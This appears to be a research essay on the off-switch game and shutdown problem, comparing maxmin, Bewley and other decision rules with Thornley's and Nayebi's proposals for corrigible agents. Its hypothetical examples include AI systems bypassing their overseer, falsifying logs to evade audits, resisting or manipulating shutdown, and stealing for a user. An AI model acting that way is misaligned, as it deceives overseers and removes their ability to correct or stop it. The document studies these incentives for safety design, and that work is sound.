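Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to Good's theorem. Neth replies that a machine with imprecise probabilities may not value learning about Alice's preferences, and so may have no incentive to defer to her.

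The original off-switch result doesn't depend on Good's theorem, which fails for ambiguity-averse machines. If the human is rational, the result follows from comparing the options for each value of U.

| | If U is positive | If U is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U, a loss |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Deferring matches the better of the other two options in both columns. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high as theirs under every probability in the machine's set, and its lowest expected utility is at least as high as their lowest. A maxmin machine therefore never strictly prefers to bypass the human. The same is true of a machine that uses the Hurwicz rule, the smooth model or minimax regret, and maximality always permits deferring.

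The second half of the theorem also holds for a maxmin machine, which strictly prefers to defer if every probability in a closed set gives U some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. Under the probability that makes deferring worth least, acting and switching off are both worth less than deferring, and their worst cases can't be better than their values under that probability.

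If the set is wide enough to include certainty that the plan is bad, the machine can be indifferent between deferring and switching itself off. Suppose that the hotel is worth 30 to Alice if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't, and that Rob thinks the chance that she likes it could be anything from 0 to 1. Booking guarantees only −20, while deferring and switching off both guarantee 0. If having to answer the question is worth −1 to Alice, deferring guarantees only −1, so Rob switches itself off without asking. An assistant that put the chance at 60% would have asked as long as answering was no worse than −8 for Alice.

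This makes Rob less useful, but Rob isn't resisting being switched off. Machines that aren't ambiguity-averse also have trouble when asking isn't free. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original game's main results hold only if human feedback is free.

Ambiguity can also lead a machine to give up more payoff to ask a human. In this example, a maxmin machine judges all three options by p, the lowest chance that Alice likes the hotel. It will give up at most the smaller of 30p, the advantage of asking over switching off, and 20(1 − p), the advantage of asking over booking. If the chance is somewhere between 60% and 100%, the machine uses 60% and will give up as much as 8 to ask. A machine that settled on 80% would give up at most 4, and would book without asking if asking required more.

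### Hearing a report and handing over the decision

A maxmin machine has no reason to avoid Alice's verdict, because a rational verdict reveals whether U is positive, and after that no ambiguity remains that could change the machine's choice. The agent at the two urns pays to avoid evidence because that evidence is only a partial report, which may leave the important part unknown or make it matter more.

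We can recreate the two-urn refusal in the hotel example. Suppose a room is worth 3 to Alice if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. She is equally likely to be travelling for work or for pleasure. Rob knows that she wants such rooms on half of her trips, but not whether she wants them mostly on one kind of trip. As with the urns, Rob will book the room if it isn't told the purpose of the trip, but not if it is.

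| Who decides, and with what information | Value guaranteed to Rob beforehand |
|---|---|
| Rob books without hearing anything | 1 |
| Rob hears the purpose of the trip, then chooses | 0 |
| Alice knows the purpose and how often she wants such rooms on such trips, and chooses | 1 |
| Alice knows whether she wants this room, and chooses | 1.5 |

In the third row, Alice doesn't know whether she will want this room. If she wants such rooms on at least a quarter of her trips of each kind, she approves the booking whatever the trip's purpose, which is worth 1. If she wants them less often on one kind of trip, she refuses those bookings and approves the others, which is worth between 1 and 1.5. So news of the trip's purpose does no harm when Alice is the one who acts on it.

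The same machine would therefore give up as much as 1 to avoid the report, and as much as 0.5 to let a fully informed Alice decide. Deferring gives it an ability to commit that it otherwise lacks, because it can no longer drop the plan when its own worst case changes. This works only if the system carries out Alice's verdict automatically.

Neth makes this distinction in a footnote. If the system carries out the verdict automatically, Rob might refuse to defer because the verdict could be misleading. If Rob hears the verdict and then chooses again, it might refuse because the information has negative value for it. "Deferring" might then only mean finding out what Alice wants and ignoring it. Neth adds that in the original game it makes no difference whether the system carries out the verdict automatically. The distinction also limits Neth's argument from imprecise beliefs. If the human is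 rational and getting the verdict doesn't itself lower the payoff, an aversion to information gives a machine a reason to avoid some kinds of advice, but no reason to disable its off switch.

The original result has another weakness, which doesn't involve ambiguity. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result depends not only on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human, but also on the machine having no other source of the same information. If Alice's diary recorded exactly what she wants, Rob could disable the off switch, read the diary and then choose, and still expect 18. If Alice sometimes gave the wrong verdict, Rob would do better this way than by deferring to her.

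### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when it should stop, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. If the human can choose wrongly, deferring no longer does as well as the better option for every value of U.

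Neth gives Alice a probability ε of sending the wrong signal, whatever she prefers. Rob is again 90% sure that she wants the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should bypass Alice if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The threshold falls as Rob becomes more confident that the plan is good. If p is the chance that it is good, the threshold is (1 − p) / (1 + 8p), which is 10% when p is 50% but only about 0.1% when p is 99%.

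Rob has a single probability function here and satisfies the assumptions of Good's theorem. It still wants to hear Alice's answer, as long as it can choose afterwards. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book even if she said no. So an AI can value information and still prefer not to defer, even without any ambiguity.

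Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the machine's choice depends on five quantities: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting when

P(bad) × P(human stops it, given bad) × loss > P(good) × P(human stops it, given good) × gain.

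The left side is what the human gains by stopping bad plans, and the right side is what she loses by stopping good ones. With Neth's figures, each percentage point of mistaken refusals reduces the benefit of deferring by 0.405, while each point of mistaken approvals reduces it by only 0.005. If Alice never refused a hotel she wanted, Rob would have no reason to bypass her, however many bad bookings she let through.

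The kind of mistake matters as well. Neth's Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. If Rob's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the next best option by

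σ² × (average slope of the human's response to U) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of Alice responding to U, and it grows with Rob's uncertainty. The second is what Rob would expect to lose if Alice overruled him at random, regardless of U.

A human of this kind can make many more mistakes before the machine should bypass her. When U is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, Rob should keep deferring until β reaches about 6.6. At that point, Alice gives the wrong verdict about 8% of the time, compared with Neth's limit of 1.2%. She would refuse a hotel worth 5 to her about a third of the time, but one worth 45 only about once in a thousand.

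*The Veto Variable* reports a 2017 argument by Milli and others that a machine can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions literally. Neth accepts that bypassing Alice may be reasonable if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable too. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't specify a machine's goal correctly, and they may find it just as hard to specify its prior. If Rob is wrongly confident in the plan, it will dismiss Alice's correct refusal as a mistake.

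### Ambiguity about the plan and ambiguity about the overseer

So far the machine has had exact figures for both the plan and the human. Now one of them is ambiguous, and the payoffs are still 45 and −5.

| What Rob knows | Lowest value of booking | Lowest value of deferring | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is good with chance 90%; error rate between 0 and 5% | 40 | 38.45 | Book |
| Plan is good with chance between 50% and 90%; error rate 5% | 20 | 21.25 | Defer |

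In the first row, a machine with a best guess of 1% for the error rate would defer, because deferring is worth 40.09 and booking is worth 40. The maxmin machine uses the 5% rate instead and bypasses Alice. In the second row, a machine that was 90% sure of the plan would book, because at an error rate of 5% deferring is worth only 38.45 and booking is worth 40. The maxmin machine uses the 50% chance instead and defers.

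In both rows, a maxmin machine evaluates the plan at the lowest chance that it is good and Alice at her highest error rate. Her veto is more valuable when the plan is less likely to be good, and less valuable when she errs more often. If both quantities are ambiguous, with the same ranges as in the table, deferring still guarantees 21.25 and booking 20, so the machine defers because the doubt about the plan has the larger effect. If the chance that the plan is good is between 80% and 90% instead, the doubt about Alice outweighs it, and the machine books because booking guarantees 35 and deferring only 34.15.

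The bypass in the first row could also happen without ambiguity aversion. A machine that thought every error rate from 0 to 5% equally likely would use the average of 2.5% and also book. Ambiguity aversion changes the decision only if the machine's best guess of the error rate is below 1.2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by suggesting research on machine policies that are robust to a class of human policies. A maxmin machine with a range of error rates is robust in this sense, but in the first row the robust choice is to bypass the human and book. Under minimax regret, the machine also books, because the largest regret from booking is 0.5, if Alice never errs, while the largest regret from deferring is 1.55. A Hurwicz machine books if its weight on the worst case is more than about 0.24. Maximality permits both options, since which is better depends on the error rate. If designers made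 deferring the default and let the machine depart from it only for an option that was better under every plausible error rate, it would defer as long as a rate of 1.2% or less remained plausible.

In the first row, the machine can also refuse to listen. Suppose Rob can hear Alice's verdict and then choose for itself. If she says no, the booking has an expected value of about 11 if her error rate is 5%, but −5 if she never errs. A maxmin machine therefore obeys her. Before hearing her answer, though, it values a policy of obeying at only 38.45, because the worst case for that policy is the 5% error rate. It would give up as much as 1.55 to avoid hearing her. If it could commit to ignoring her, hearing the answer would do it no harm. Making the verdict automatic doesn't help here, because that commits the machine to obeying, which it values less than not hearing the answer.

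A designer who wants a maxmin machine to defer should therefore try to reduce ambiguity about the overseer, Alice, especially about how often she stops good plans. Ambiguity about whether the plan is good can remain, and it even helps with Neth's worry about a badly chosen prior. If Alice's error rate is 5%, a machine with a single probability bypasses her when it assigns more than about 68% probability to the plan being good, even though that probability may be wrong. A maxmin machine defers if the lowest probability in its set is between about 0.6% and 68%, and switches itself off if that probability is lower.

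### Learning preferences from messages

The original game takes the machine's beliefs about U as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine learns them. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the human sends a list of comparisons, such as "I prefer this recipe to that one". The machine uses the list to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer.

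Their human sometimes makes mistakes because she can't easily tell similar options apart. The result depends on her rationality and on the machine's uncertainty:

| | Machine has no uncertainty | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts |

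In 1,000 simulated games, each with a message of 30 noisy comparisons, a machine that used only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Machines that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. If communication carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep the off switch shouldn't attach a penalty to her messages to the machine.

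In these results the machine averages over a single distribution, so its uncertainty isn't ambiguity. Something closer to ambiguity appears when the human can say that she can't tell two options apart. The payoff of deferring is then a pair of numbers, one for each option she might end up with, both slightly reduced as a penalty for imprecision. Benavoli and colleagues consider two standards. Deferring is optimal under the stricter one if the lower number is at least as high as the value of the best alternative, and under the more lenient one if the higher number is.

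The two standards can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a new option has a 90% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worth −10, while the status quo is worth 0. The human can't see differences of 3 or less, and there is a penalty of 0.5 when she can't decide. She will stop the bad option, but she can't decide on the good one, so the payoff there is 1.5 if it goes ahead and −0.5 if it doesn't. Deferring is therefore worth 1.35 under the lenient standard and −0.45 under the strict one, while acting without her is worth 0.8. The machine defers under the lenient standard and bypasses her under the strict one, which again judges her by the worst case.

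Some apparent mistakes come from how designers collect the data. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers consider a rational person with two competing aims, neither of which always comes first. If designers force her to choose between options she can't rank, she may answer differently on different days. She then looks error-prone to the machine, and a machine with no uncertainty will never defer to her. If she is allowed to answer that the options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. Allowing that answer would also remove one source of ambiguity about her error rate for a maxmin machine, because it would no longer have to guess which inconsistencies were mistakes.

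### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant, but a real overseer often knows less than the machine about the machine's planned action. Garber and colleagues show that, in that case, even a machine that shares a rational human's goals may do better to bypass her. In their example, a machine has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

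| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. The dominance argument fails because the human's verdict now depends only on the part of the action's value that she can see.

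Ambiguity changes this result, but it doesn't make the machine bypass her more often. Let r be the chance that the system is version 2.0, and suppose the machine knows only that r is between 20% and 80%. Before it sees the code, the plan of running legacy code and asking about modern code is worth 1.5 + 0.5r, or at least 1.6. This guarantee is possible because a higher r makes running legacy code worse but asking about modern code better. If the machine then sees legacy code, running it is worth 3 − 4r, which could be as low as −0.2, so a maxmin machine that can't commit to the plan switches itself off. It still asks about modern code, but its policy now guarantees only 0.5.

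Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side has all the information the other has, it can make the decision alone without any loss. When each side has information the other lacks, giving the human more information or the machine less can make the machine defer *less* often. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), Tong examines what the human learns about the machine. In a contextual bandit, each round brings a new situation that earlier actions don't affect. Tong builds on Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to use limited human oversight and leaves out uncertainty about preferences.

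A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of damage at 30%. She therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that asking wouldn't change her decision, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

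If both sides understood that the robot asks only about damaged shelves, the operator would stop it. The robot isn't sure she minds accidents this much, but asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she does were above 100/840, or about 12%. Tong attributes the avoidable harm to communication that isn't credible. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from the accidents or from seeing the robot ask.

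Tong's players share a single prior, but we can add ambiguity in three places:

- The operator thinks the chance of damage is between 20% and 40%. By the maxmin rule, the grab could be worth as little as −78, so she stops it when the robot asks. An ambiguity-averse *human* removes the failure.
- The robot doesn't know whether the operator minds accidents, and puts the chance between 5% and 50%. If it expects her to heed its question, it judges both asking and not asking by the 50% figure, and asks. A robot with a single estimate of 10% wouldn't.
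- The robot puts the chance that she minds accidents at exactly 50%, but thinks the chance that she will heed its question, if she does mind, is between 10% and 90%. Leaving out payoffs that are the same either way, not asking is worth −420 and asking could be worth as little as −478. The robot goes ahead without asking, although with a best guess of 50% it would have asked.

The last two cases match the hotel results. The robot asks when it is unsure what the human wants, but not when it is unsure whether she will respond properly. Designers could remove the second kind of uncertainty without changing the robot's decision rule, for example by making the system stop automatically whenever the robot asks and stay stopped until the operator has looked into why.

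## When the AI has a goal of its own

In the off-switch game, the machine's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, so it has a reason to let her decide. Suppose instead that the hospital's ordering system has come to value full shelves for their own sake, whatever the patients need. If the pharmacists read its log, they may cut its orders or shut it down. The system learns nothing when they read the log, so its attitude to receiving information doesn't matter here. It can leave the log alone, or falsify it and risk being caught. A worst-case rule ranks these options as it would rank any two bets.

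### Comply or resist

Suppose first that the pharmacists have a written policy of cutting orders to a fixed level when a system orders too much, and that this level is worth a sure 4 to the system. Falsifying the log is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, and the chance that it works is somewhere between 20% and 90%. A system that used the midpoint, 55%, would value falsifying the log at 5.5 and do it. A maxmin system uses the lowest chance, 20%, so it values falsifying the log at 2 and complies.

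A second hospital has no written policy. The pharmacists might barely restrict the system or cut nearly all its orders, so complying could be worth anything from 1 to 7. Resisting is known to be worth 3.5. The midpoint for complying is 4, which favours complying, but the maxmin system values complying at its worst case, 1, and therefore resists.

| | Comply | Resist | Midpoint choice | Maxmin choice |
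|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy, unknown chance of success | 4 | 2 to 9 | Resist (5.5) | Comply (4 against 2) |
| No policy, known value of resistance | 1 to 7 | 3.5 | Comply (4) | Resist (3.5 against 1) |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real system. Ambiguity aversion can favor either accepting or resisting oversight, because it counts against whichever option is more ambiguous.

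Other rules give different answers. With only two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as the midpoint in both hospitals. A system using it resists in the first, where the largest regret is 5 from complying and 2 from resisting, and complies in the second, where the largest regret is 2.5 from complying and 3.5 from resisting. A Hurwicz system complies in the first hospital if its weight on the worst case is above about 0.71, and resists in the second if that weight is above about 0.58. Maximality permits either option in both hospitals.

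Overseers can therefore lower a maxmin system's incentive to resist by treating it more predictably, provided this raises the lowest value of complying. If the second hospital adopted a policy that made complying worth between 3.6 and 4.4, the midpoint would still be 4, but the maxmin system would now comply. Ruling out only the most lenient treatment would also make the pharmacists more predictable, but it wouldn't change the maxmin system's incentive. Guaranteeing a higher minimum also limits what the pharmacists can do. If a permanent shutdown is worth 0 to the system, they can't promise it at least 3.6 and keep the right to shut it down permanently.

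Ambiguity about the outcome also lowers the incentive to resist. The maxmin system complied at the first hospital only because it didn't know the audit rate and assumed the worst case. If the hospital announced that its audits catch exactly 55% of falsified logs, resistance would have a known value of 4.5, and the system would resist.

A maxmin system wouldn't give up any payoff to learn its chance of success, because in the worst case it would learn that the chance was 20%, comply and get 4, the same as now. An expected-utility maximiser that thought every chance from 20% to 90% equally likely would give up as much as about 0.29 to know. But if the maxmin system learned for free that its chance was above 40%, it would resist. Keeping safeguards secret therefore works only while the system can't discover them, and it also prevents people outside the hospital from checking them.

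### Bewley's inertia rule

A designer might prefer a rule that depends less on these ranges. Under Truman Bewley's inertia rule, which also stops an agent from dropping its plans, an agent leaves its status quo only for something better under every probability in its set. If the ordering system treats complying as its status quo, it complies in both hospitals, because resisting is worse under some plausible probability. But the rule protects oversight only if the system treats being overseen as its status quo. A system that already falsifies its log, and treats that as the status quo, will go on falsifying it in both hospitals, because complying isn't better under every probability either.

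The status quo is easy to get wrong. If a hospital adds a log to a system that has run without one for a year, the system's status quo may be to run unmonitored. When a pharmacist orders a shutdown, "keep running" and "obey the pharmacists" could each count as leaving things as they are. Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem, objects to rules of this kind because some choices have no obvious status quo. A designer could specify the status quo directly, for example as whatever the pharmacists' current instructions require, but the system would then have to apply that definition correctly in unforeseen situations.

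People also tend to favor the status quo. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, describes a 2006 experiment in which Roca and others gave people one of the options in an Ellsberg-type choice and then offered to exchange it. People tended to keep what they had, even when it was ambiguous and the alternative wasn't. If an AI behaved the same way, it could continue whatever it was already doing, whether accepting oversight or evading it, even if that was the more ambiguous option.

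Even with the right status quo, inertia no longer keeps the system from resisting once resistance is better under every probability it considers. If falsifying the log had between a 45% and 90% chance of working, it would be worth at least 4.5, and the system would give up its sure 4. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) propose a stricter rule in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, which compares the new option's worst case with the status quo's *best* case. The two rules agree when the status quo has a sure payoff. They differ if complying is worth anything from 1 to 7, depending on the probability, and resisting is always worth 1 more. Bewley's agent would then resist, but an agent with the stricter rule would comply, because resisting could be worth as little as 2 and complying as much as 7.

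The drawback is indecision. Bewley's rule is so demanding that it leaves many pairs of options unranked, as *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) points out, and the stricter rule ranks even fewer. A hospital system that used it for every decision would hardly ever change a drug order. One of Ortoleva's models suggests a compromise. The agent uses a large set of probabilities to decide whether to leave the status quo. It applies the maxmin rule to a smaller set inside that one when there is no status quo or when it compares options that both beat the status quo. This would let a designer make a system very reluctant to leave oversight without making it equally cautious about everything else.

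Requiring a switch to be better under every probability also prevents a series of switches from leaving the agent with something worse than it started with. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) contrasts Bewley's preferences, which are transitive but leave some options unranked, with "justifiable" preferences, which rank all options but aren't transitive. Justifiable preferences count one option as at least as good as another if it is at least as good under *some* probability. Suppose an event could have any probability from 0 to 1. An agent that switched whenever a switch was justifiable could swap a sure 4 for a bet paying 5 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and then swap the bet for a sure 3. Under Bewley's preferences, if each step away from oversight is better under every probability, then so is the whole sequence.

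### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Inertia makes a system reluctant to resist, but the system may still prefer to keep running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks what preferences would make an agent both safe to shut down and useful. The agent should shut down when people press a button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why such an agent is difficult to design.

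In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. People press it with chance g if the agent leaves it alone, and with a lower chance f if the agent interferes to prevent it. The agent gets P if they press the button and U if they don't. If the agent prefers U to P, it interferes, because this raises the chance of U from 1 − g to 1 − f. If it prefers P to U, it tries to cause people to press the button, by the same reasoning. The main assumptions are that the agent looks one step ahead, has transitive preferences, doesn't mind interfering as such, and prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers.

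So we would like an agent with no preference between U and P. The second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent). Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from zero to five facts in either a short or a long run, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. For each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent finds exactly as good. It is therefore indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and has a preference about shutdown in at least 30.

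The third theorem is about patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, and is indifferent between immediate shutdown and shutdown after a step in which it discovers nothing. Then it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering 101 in the next step. A more patient agent will give up more. An agent with no patience would be of little use, so designers face a trade-off between making the agent useful and limiting what it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown.

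Thornley's agents have a single probability function, but ambiguity aversion doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. Maxmin preferences are complete and transitive, so exact ties remain rare. A maxmin agent can violate the assumption about better chances, but that doesn't make it leave the button alone. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 10q to the agent and being shut down and replaced is worth 9 − 10q, where q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Continuing guarantees at least 2 and replacement at least 1, so the agent prefers to continue. But an even chance of the two is worth 4.5 whatever q is, so the agent would most like the button to be pressed exactly half the time. It therefore has a reason to cause more pressing if people would otherwise press the button 10% of the time, and to prevent some if they would press it 80% of the time.

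### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) defines a trajectory as the whole sequence of states and actions in an agent's life, and its length as the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may have any ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has none between trajectories of different lengths. Lacking a preference between two trajectories means that the agent would choose at random if offered only those two.

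Thornley tests the idea on an agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and resisting would use up resources worth one paperclip.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting does, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. It gives no weight to the better chance of a long life that resisting would bring, because it doesn't prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley compares it to a customer who has no favourite among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel and so won't bribe the seller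 to bias the spin. Petersen explains in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* that an agent can be this unconcerned about shutdown times in general only if it has real gaps in its preferences.

Maximality also leaves options unranked, but for another reason. A maximality agent can't rank complying and resisting in the first hospital because its probabilities disagree about which is better. If it learned the chance of success, it could rank them. It could also rank them if the prize for resisting rose from 10 to 21, since resistance would then be worth at least 4.2. Thornley's agent has gaps in what it values, so they remain when it knows every probability, and no prize is large enough to close them. (Thornley also uses the name "Maximality", but for a condition on preferences. It says that an agent chooses at random among the options it doesn't rank below any other, and it involves no set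 of probabilities.)

This is attractive to a designer worried about ambiguity. In the paperclip example, the agent would allow early shutdown even if the chances of it were completely unknown, because allowing it is better for each possible length of the agent's life. But this protection covers only shutdown. In the second hospital, the pharmacists might cut the system's orders and leave it running. Complying and resisting could then lead to lives of the same length. If so, the system's ordinary preferences would apply, and a maxmin system would still falsify its log. Thornley deliberately sets aside the wider aim of making an AI accept modification.

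One objection is that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited by money pumps, series of trades in which they end up paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences, including those that make it safe. Thornley replies that it can instead be resolute and keep to its plan. Another worry is that the agent will resist at random, since it chooses at random between lives of different lengths. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice outside training, because each of its options gives every length some chance. It can therefore compare its options length by length, as in the table.

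That comparison favours shutdown only if resisting takes away from the agent's goal. It nearly always does, because it uses time and energy the agent could have put towards that goal. One exception is when an agent happens to build a factory on top of its off switch, and for this Thornley suggests having several switches. A harder exception arises when the agent can learn about the world from having survived. If the paperclip agent resists and is still running, it may infer that it is powerful and expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late, and the argument no longer applies.

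Thornley has two main replies. First, surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would barely try. In the example, its chance of avoiding early shutdown rises only from 10% to 10.01%. Second, an agent that allows shutdown and survives learns that people will let it pursue its goal. Thornley expects this second effect to matter more, because agents will probably be more uncertain about people's cooperation than about their own power. For a maxmin agent, that greater uncertainty about cooperation could instead be a reason to resist, much as ambiguity about how people would respond made the system resist in the second hospital.

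Thornley accepts that these agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of early shutdown if it steals and a 1% chance if it works. If it avoids early shutdown, it will earn another $100 either way. The agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as bad, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted.

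The last objection concerns what Thornley calls managing the news. Suppose that before an agent hears good or bad news about its prospects, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the news is good. Late shutdowns will then coincide with good news more often, which in Thornley's example raises the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33. So the agent builds the robot if it is free. Thornley replies that an agent can do this only if it can bind itself in advance, and that binding itself will normally have a cost. If the robot costs $1, the agent in the example doesn't build it.

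This reply is in tension with the reply about money pumps. A resolute agent can already commit itself to a plan, so without building anything, it could plan to resist if the news was good, though it would still lose something by resisting. The same ability to commit would make information harmless to an ambiguity-averse agent. A designer who gives an agent this ability, whether to prevent money pumps or to make information harmless, has to check what the agent would then plan to do about its own shutdown.

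### Ranking obedience above every task

A designer can leave the AI's preference for a longer life in place and outweigh it with a stronger preference for obeying shutdown commands. Benavoli and colleagues start from an AI whose preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about tasks. Its utility is then the sum of two parts, one for its shutdown status and one for the task. They prove that the AI will follow shutdown instructions, whatever the tasks, only if the shutdown part depends on the human's command, rewarding shutting down when she says "shut down" and staying on when she doesn't.

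They don't think a machine can safely learn this from examples of human choices. If the data left out the command and mostly showed people choosing shutdown, the machine would learn to shut itself down all the time. So they would build the reward for obedience into the machine and let it learn only the value of tasks.

A finite reward for obeying a shutdown command isn't enough, because the machine could gain more by ignoring the command and finishing enough tasks. If each task is worth 10, a reward of 25 outweighs two tasks but not three. An infinite reward would outweigh any number of tasks, but every obedient option would then be worth infinity, and the machine couldn't tell a good task from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexical ranking, in which the machine first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers task value only to break ties. No number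 of tasks can then make up for disobedience, and the machine can still choose well among obedient options.

They themselves raise an objection to rankings of this kind. If "do not kill" came before every task, a machine might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They reply that "shut down when told" is clearer than "do not kill", and that people can prepare for the consequences of a shutdown. For example, an aircraft's autopilot can hand over to a pilot, and other systems can move to a safe state.

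The reply works when the machine can simply obey, but it is weaker when the machine can only affect the chance that it will obey. If an extra test of its off switch would raise that chance from 99.90% to 99.91%, a machine that ranks that chance above everything else would choose the test over any amount of useful work. The machine's model also takes the human's command as given, when the machine may be able to influence it. For example, a hospital system could obey every command it received and still falsify its log so that nobody saw a reason to send one.

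Benavoli and colleagues also reply to critics who think an AI should learn with sets of probabilities. They argue that a machine can use ordinary Bayesian learning, with precise probabilities, to learn incomplete human preferences. They leave open how the machine should update its beliefs over time and how to implement the lexical ranking.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, covers the falsified log as well. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five terms:

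α₁ × deference + α₂ × access to the switch + α₃ × truthfulness + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task reward.

The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it uses finite weights. This can work because the task reward has an upper limit B, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no task reward can make up for a loss on an earlier term. In a single step, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then maximises the task reward.

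This also deals with ambiguity about how people will respond, because the agent knows whether it is waiting for approval. Waiting scores 2α₁ more than acting under every probability in its set. In the second hospital, any reward above 2.5 for complying would make the maxmin system comply. If payoffs always lie between 0 and 10, a reward above 10 would be enough for any set of probabilities.

It is harder to extend the guarantee to many steps. Nayebi's theorem for that case requires each safety margin to be larger than

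2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. One of the margins is smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄, since the earlier weights are all bigger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward in the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only very impatient agents, in line with the trade-off that Thornley found. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps for more patient agents, but larger weights also increase the sum in brackets.

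Nayebi states that an agent can accept correction and still do harm. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer stops every action that looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. If someone tampers with an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi therefore proposes checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps, which a computer can do efficiently.

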